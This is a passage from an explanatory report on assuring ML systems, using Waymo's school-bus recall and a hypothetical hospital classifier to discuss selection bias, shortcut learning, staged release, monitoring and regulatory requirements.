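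According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software already included features to avoid blocking school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

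Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before August, the new prediction method cannot explain those.

The fix would have made no difference in the Austin case where a remote assistant wrongly told a car that the bus had no active signals. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March. It was soon investigating another violation, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB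 investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

In November 2026 NHTSA began a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

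The query does not show that the fix failed. The affected software was widely used for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. If there had been 15 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 7.5 to 1.7.

A crash count would have missed this fault because nobody crashed. A test of perception alone would probably have missed it too, since the cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus. A simulation would have revealed it only if it ran the complete software and kept the bus stationary for long enough. The fault would show up in a count of violations per stopped bus, and Waymo found it in October while analysing a rise in such events. By the rule of three, about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation are needed to show that the violation rate is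 below one in 1,000. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so a large fleet could collect that evidence quickly during term.

Besides the problem with school buses, Waymo also issued recalls in November over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA said an earlier recall covered driving into standing water on faster roads.

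### Choosing the winner by its own score

Suppose the hospital trains 50 classifiers that are all right 90% of the time, and estimates each one's accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points. An ordinary test on 225 cases would be about that precise. The estimates will differ by luck, and the highest will be well above 90%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high on average by

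standard error × expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve

| Classifiers compared | Expected maximum | Overstatement with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 points |

The best of the 50 would have an estimated error rate of 5.5%, when the true rate is 10%. The same kind of luck produced the 71% accuracy on Varoquaux's brain scans with swapped labels.

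The overstatement is smaller when the classifiers' errors are correlated, for instance because the team tests them all on the same patients. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls to about 2.2 points. It also falls when some classifiers are truly better than others. If true accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score is too high by about 3.2 points, but the winner is also about 3.2 points better than the average classifier. Choosing by a noisy score is therefore still worthwhile, but it is a mistake to put the winning score in the safety case.

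Selecting the best-scoring model biases estimates from cross-validation, label-free methods and small test sets. The same bias arises when a team computes several label-free estimates for one classifier and reports the most flattering. Certificates are less affected, because a PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior holds for every posterior at once. A team that tries 50 priors has to add ln 50, or about 3.9, to the divergence. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, 2% training error and a divergence of 20, this raises the certificate only from 7.1% to 7.6%.

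For the other measures, the team can detect the problem by testing the winning classifier on fresh labelled cases and seeing how far its score falls. Fresh cases from the same hospital won't help if the classifier scored well by using a shortcut that works only there. If 49 classifiers use signs of the disease and one uses a shortcut that is slightly more accurate at that hospital, choosing the highest score will tend to select the one that uses the shortcut.

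### Measures that share an assumption

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on these ink marks. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate network on such photographs has to use them. It would lose that clue in a clinic that runs it before a doctor examines the patient.

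The hospital's classifier could have the same fault. Suppose technicians place a small metal marker on patients a doctor already suspects have the disease. The training set has 500 ill patients, 490 of them with a marker, and 500 healthy ones, 10 of them with a marker. One classifier labels a patient ill whenever it sees the marker. The other looks for signs of the disease and misclassifies 25 patients in each group.

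To calculate the evidence, we give each classifier's accuracy a uniform prior between 0 and 100%. For the certificates, we give each classifier a prior probability of one half, which makes the divergence 0.69.

| | Marker classifier | Disease classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training errors in 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Log evidence | −102.5 | −202.6 |
| Certificate at 95% confidence | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Confidence, which matches accuracy | 98% | 95% |
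| Confidence at a hospital without markers | 98% | 95% |
| Miss rate at that hospital | 100% | 5% |

The classifier that would miss every ill patient at the second hospital scores better on every measure available before release. The measures are calculated correctly and describe the first hospital accurately. They agree because they all depend on the same 1,000 patients, for whom the marker predicts the diagnosis very well. An ensemble wouldn't help if all its networks had learned to use the marker.

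An assessor who counts these three figures as independent evidence will be far too confident. Suppose each has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. All three would miss it 0.1% of the time if they failed independently, but could miss it 10% of the time if they fail for the same reason.

A useful second check has to depend on something else. The team could erase the marker from the training images and see whether the classifier changes its answers. This requires no new patients or diagnoses. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. But someone has to suspect the marker first, and a faint difference between two scanners is much harder to notice than a piece of metal. At the second hospital, the classifier would label every patient healthy, and doctors who know roughly how common the disease is should find that suspicious.

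### What an ordinary held-out test would have caught

It would be unfair to blame all these failures on substitutes for testing. In several cases, a held-out test from the same source would have missed the fault or did miss it:

| Fault | Held-out test from the same source | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's definition of sepsis | Misses it if the labels come from billing codes | Clinically defined cases at each hospital |
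| Pneumonia network's drop in Indiana | Missed it | X-rays from a third hospital system |
| Differences between retinal networks | Missed most of them | Images from the new camera |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | Missed it in the overall figure | The same X-rays, split by drain |
| Passing school buses | Catches it only if the complete software meets enough stopped buses | Violations per stopped bus |
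| Inflated score of the best of 50 | Catches it, if the team didn't use the test to choose | The same test |
| Reliance on the marker | Misses it | The same scans with the marker erased |

Researchers still often test models only on data from one source. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* reviewed 75 studies. Only 27 reported testing a model on outside data, and only three had prospective evidence.

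### Whether an imperfect measure is better than none

Defenders of imperfect measures can reply that the alternative is often worse. Doctors also miss sepsis, and when the second version of Epic's model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the condition, depending on the health system. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five apparently did in the Austin case. Waymo said in January that it was confident its cars did better than people around school buses, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), but the article gives no figures for the comparison.

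These measures are also useful for rejecting models. Suppose one in five candidate classifiers has a serious fault, and a measure rejects half of the faulty ones and a tenth of the sound ones. About 12% of those that pass are then faulty, instead of 20%. A hospital that has no other check should use the measure.

The argument fails if people skip a better check because a classifier passed the measure. Suppose a review by the hospital's doctors would catch 80% of the faulty classifiers. The faulty classifiers that got through would then equal 4% of all candidates with the review alone, 10% with the measure alone, and 2% with both, provided that the two don't tend to miss the same faults.

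## Deciding on release and checking afterwards

The hospital has to decide what its classifier will be allowed to do before it can decide whether to release it. A test on 20 diseased patients is far too small if the classifier will send patients home on its own, but it may be enough if a doctor still reads every scan.

### A short safety case for the classifier

Suppose the hospital scans 500 patients a month, of whom five have the disease. The team has trained the classifier on 40 of its 60 diseased patients and kept 20 for testing. It wants to use the classifier as a second reader, which means that a doctor reads each scan and records a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's answer. The team makes this claim:

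For adults whom doctors send for a scan on this hospital's current scanner, adding this version of the classifier will not increase the number of missed cases and will falsely flag fewer than 3% of healthy patients.

| Supporting claim | Measure | Assumption | Evidence for the assumption | Needs labelled cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This network is the best candidate | Cross-validation or Bayesian evidence | The ranking holds for new patients | None needed, because the safety claim doesn't depend on it | Only the training cases |
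| It misses fewer than 13.9% of ill patients | No misses in 20 held-out patients | Future patients resemble these 20 | Hospital records of disease stage and symptoms | Yes |
| It raises false alarms for fewer than 3% of healthy patients | 20 false alarms in 1,000 held-out patients | The same | The same | Yes |
| It doesn't rely on a shortcut | Erasing markers and text from the scans | The team has thought of the right shortcuts | Doctors' review of the classifier's errors | No new ones |
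| New scans resemble the old ones | Comparison of unlabelled scans | A harmful change would be visible in the scans | Audits after release | Yes, for the audits |
| Doctors read as carefully as before | The share of ill patients they find before seeing the classifier's answer | The hospital eventually learns of the cases they miss | Follow-up of a random sample | Yes |

The last row matters most. A second reader can only add detections, so missed cases can increase only if doctors become less careful. Suppose doctors alone miss 10% of ill patients, and the classifier misses 13.9%. If their errors are independent and doctors act on every flag, together they miss only 1.4%. But if doctors start relying on the classifier and miss 20%, the combined figure could be anywhere up to 13.9%, depending on how far their errors overlap. Anything above 10% would be worse than having no classifier.

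### Expanding as safe operation accumulates

A driverless taxi company can't have a person check every decision, so it limits the public's exposure by starting with a few cars and adding more while nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast the fleet can expand. They work out how much further it can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit, rather than trying to prove that the death rate is below some tiny figure. A mishap can be any event the company wants to avoid, such as a serious crash.

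Let θ be the company's confidence, before any driving, that the cars have no dangerous fault. Let k be the amount of future driving divided by the amount of past driving, and let y be the chance that faulty cars would have completed the past driving without a mishap. By Bayes' rule, the chance of no mishap in the future driving is

[θ + (1 − θ) y^(1 + k)] / [θ + (1 − θ) y]

Nobody knows y, so the method takes the value that gives the lowest answer, as conservative Bayesian inference does in general. For θ = 80% and k = 3, the worst value is about 0.6, and the chance of no mishap is about 90%. A company that accepts a 10% risk can therefore plan three times as much driving as it has already completed. In Bishop and colleagues' example, it does so like this:

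| Month | Cars | Mishap-free vehicle-months so far | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company then keeps nine cars on the road, its allowance lasts 39/9 months, or about 4.3 months. The allowance grows as long as there is no mishap.

The example only needs 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. Nobody could reasonably be 80% confident that a neural network driving in a city has no dangerous faults. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, an accident rate of one per 100 million kilometres gives a 1% chance of an accident in the first 100 vehicle-months, which is small enough to ignore at this stage but not later.

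Past driving cannot replace prior confidence for long. To be 95% sure of no mishap, the company needs the following:

| Future driving as a multiple of past driving | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so after t years without a mishap the allowance lasts another (√(k + 1) − 1) × t years. With k = 3, a year of driving without a mishap covers only one more year, compared with three for a fleet of fixed size.

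These calculations assume that the cars and the driving conditions stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test car can't sample every region where the fleet will operate. They see the method as suited to machines in controlled places such as mines, and to the first months of a vehicle for public roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work on how much the driving done before a software update still counts afterwards, including when the company has done little driving since.

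A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because the argument depends on confidence that there is no fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a safe car should have no serious accidents. In a large fleet, even safe cars eventually have some, and the method does not cover that stage.

The hospital can release the classifier in stages, allowing it to do more at each one. It could first run the classifier without showing anyone the results, then use it as a second reader, and much later let it clear some patients without a doctor. For the last stage, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 diseased patients without a miss, or about five years at five such patients a month.

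### The public bears the risk of the test

The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that testing of this kind, relying on arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and releasing updates in phases all expose other road users to undue risk.

The taxi example shows why this objection is serious. No driving precedes the first month, so the risk of a mishap in that month could be as high as 20%. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a cyclist who shares a street with the first taxi can neither read about the risks nor refuse to take part, and may never ride in one of the taxis.

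Bishop and colleagues' method at least makes the risk explicit, so a regulator can reject it. Expanding slowly also makes it more likely that a fault will appear while few cars are on the road. But neither point justifies the first month. The company needs enough evidence from simulation, closed tracks and driving with a human ready to take over to make that month acceptable by itself.

The talk proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on testing. The company could do this by expanding only while observations support the assumptions in its safety case. It would then stop expanding after a taxi passed a stopped school bus, even if nobody was hurt, because the safety case assumed that this would not happen. This seems a better rule than waiting for a crash, since broken assumptions are usually much more common than crashes.

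### Silent trials and random audits

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the classifier on every new patient and records its answers without showing them to doctors. This tests the finished software on the patients it is meant for without putting them at risk. Six months would yield about 30 ill patients, and if the classifier missed none of them, the limit on its miss rate would be 9.5%. Adding the 20 earlier test patients would lower the limit to 5.8%, provided neither the classifier nor the population has changed.

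A taxi company can run new software in the same way while the old software drives. This works well for perception, because the company can check later whether the new software detected a cyclist. It works less well for driving decisions, because other road users react to what the old software does. If the new software would have braked and the old software didn't, the recording doesn't show how they would have reacted to the braking.

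The hospital also needs random audits, because it will rarely learn about ill patients whom both the doctor and the classifier called healthy. Suppose the classifier labels 485 of a month's 500 scans healthy, and experts can re-examine 100 of those 485. Choosing the 100 at random would turn up very few missed cases. The hospital could instead examine the 50 scans that came closest to being flagged, plus 50 drawn at random from the other 435. Each miss in the random 50 then counts as 435/50, or 8.7, misses. This weighting keeps the estimate of total misses unbiased, and checking the closest scans finds more of the misses if they tend to be close calls.

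Alarms on input changes need no labels. Software can track the brightness of the scans, patients' ages and the share of scans the classifier flags, and may detect a new scanner within days, but it can't show whether the change does any harm. If the hospital tracks 50 such figures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, it will get about one false alarm every two weeks, and staff may start to ignore all the alarms.

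Popov criticises periodic safety reviews because they often collect data for a year or longer before anyone acts. He proposes that each car apply the whole fleet's accident rate in each driving condition to its own mix of conditions. A taxi that drives mostly in snow could then get a warning while the rest of the fleet keeps operating. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updates the level of confidence as evidence comes in.

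### An alarm that can be checked after every scan

Suppose experts label a random 100 scans a month, and the hospital tolerates an error rate of 4%. It could raise an alarm in any month with eight or more errors. If the true error rate is exactly 4%, each month has a 4.8% chance of a false alarm, which is acceptable for a single check. But over 12 months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 44%.

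A sequential test avoids this problem. The hospital starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.5 after each error and by 0.9375 after each correct answer, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. At an error rate of 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2.5 + 0.96 × 0.9375 = 1. The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can check the score after every scan indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. If the true error rate is 10% from the start, the alarm comes after about 100 scans on average.

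This test is slow to notice a classifier that works well at first and gets worse later. After a good year, the score is so close to zero that a rise in the error rate to 10% would take about another 1,000 scans to detect. A points rule that can't fall below zero is better for this purpose:

1. Start at 0 points.
2. Add 14 points for each error.
3. Subtract 1 point for each correct answer, but never go below 0.
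4. Raise an alarm at 70 points.

Points tend to build up only when the error rate is above 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Treating the scans as independent, the average waiting times from 0 points are:

| True error rate | Scans before an alarm | Time at 100 scans a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 5,400 | 4.5 years |
| 6% | About 600 | 6 months |
| 10% | About 120 | 5 weeks |

The first row is the average time to a false alarm, and the others are detection delays. Any monitor that detects late changes quickly will eventually raise a false alarm. The hospital can make false alarms less frequent by raising the threshold, but detecting real changes will then take longer too.

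Random scans include too few ill patients for this rule to detect misses, so the hospital can run a second test using every patient it knows to be ill. If it tolerates a miss rate of 5% and the true rate is 20%, a multiplying test like the one above takes about 25 ill patients to raise an alarm. With five ill patients a month, that takes five months. The classifier will have missed about five of the 25 by then, which is a good reason to keep a doctor reading every scan.

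The team should also decide before release what each alarm triggers. For example, any alarm on misses could return the classifier to a silent trial until the team has found the cause.

### Labels that arrive late or depend on the model

Doctors can usually confirm or reject a flagged case within weeks, but they may discover a missed case only when the patient gets worse. Suppose 60 ill patients have scans in one year, and the classifier flags 57 of them. Soon afterwards, the hospital knows about 57 detections and no misses, so the miss rate appears to be zero. A year later it learns of the other three, and the rate becomes 5%. A chart of the miss rate by month will therefore make recent months look better than they were. The hospital should compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up, for instance one year after each scan.

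The classifier can also influence the labels. Suppose it flags 80 of 100 ill patients, and doctors confirm all 80. It classifies the other 20 as healthy, which reassures the doctors, so they diagnose only five of them. The records then show 85 ill patients, of whom the classifier found 80, so it appears to find 94% of ill patients when it actually finds 80%. If the team retrains the classifier on these records, it will learn to classify patients like the 15 undiagnosed ones as healthy.

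Successful warnings can distort records in the opposite direction. If an alert leads doctors to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm.

Having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the classifier's answer prevents part of the problem. The hospital can also hide the answer for a random share of patients, and give a random sample a full diagnostic work-up regardless of how the scan was read. The work-up has to be safe enough to offer to people who are probably healthy, which rules out many biopsies.

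Similarly, when a safety driver takes over, the taxi company can't observe what the car would have done. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling rate of takeovers is useful for planning but shouldn't be the basis of a safety decision.

### What standards and regulators ask for in late 2026

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, built around the safety case. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a particular held-out test, so developers may use other evidence if they can justify it. Bishop and colleagues note that the developer updates the safety case with feedback from operation.

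ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera can't see through glare. To follow it, developers must test known dangerous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They can combine simulation, track tests and road tests. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It treats test data as separate from the data used for training and tuning, and covers monitoring after release. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

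UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety evidence with physical tests on tracks and public roads. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in June 2026, adds a safety case, an audited safety management system and reports from cars in service. Manufacturers may use simulation if they show that it is credible, but it does not replace all the physical tests. The physical tests serve a similar purpose to held-out data, but they contain far too few cases to establish the rate of rare failures.

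The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more specific about test data in its non-binding draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the final version of which is on its B-list of planned guidance. FDA says that manufacturers should keep test data away from developers, generally take it from sites that supplied no development data, and report results for subgroups. It gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate. Manufacturers who submit synthetic data have to explain how they generated it and why it is suitable. The draft also covers performance monitoring and data drift, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

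Under FDA's final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes in advance, along with how it will develop and test them and how they might affect safety. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. In the December 2024 text, FDA lists acceptance criteria, set beforehand, as part of the plan and says that test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning. FDA uses "tuning data" for what machine-learning researchers call a validation set, so a manufacturer who reports "validation" results should specify which kind of data it means.

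In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The possible evidence ranges from past patient data, through silent trials, to prospective studies, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's paper is not guidance, and it does not cover ordinary image classifiers like the hospital's.

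The EU AI Act comes closest to making a held-out test a legal duty. For high-risk systems trained on data, Article 10 requires suitable training, validation and testing datasets. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not provide for replacing the test data with a certificate or a label-free estimate. Providers must also monitor their systems after release.

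An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so the Act's accuracy duties do not apply directly to the taxis.

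| Text | Does it require a held-out test? | Does it accept substitutes? |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | No particular test | Yes, if the safety case justifies them |
| ISO 21448 | Validation, but no particular dataset | Yes, a justified mix of simulation and physical tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Expects separate test data | As supporting evidence |
| UN regulations | Physical tests, not a held-out dataset | Credible simulation, for part of the evidence |
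| FDA guidance | Recommends independent data, generally from other sites | Synthetic data, if justified |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems trained on data, once the duties apply | No provision for replacing the test |

The FDA's preference for test cases from other sites could help the hospital. If three other hospitals each contributed 60 diseased patients and the classifier missed none of the 180, the upper limit on its miss rate across those hospitals would be 1.7%. Five such hospitals would supply the 299 patients needed for the 1% claim, and the team could train on all 60 of its own.
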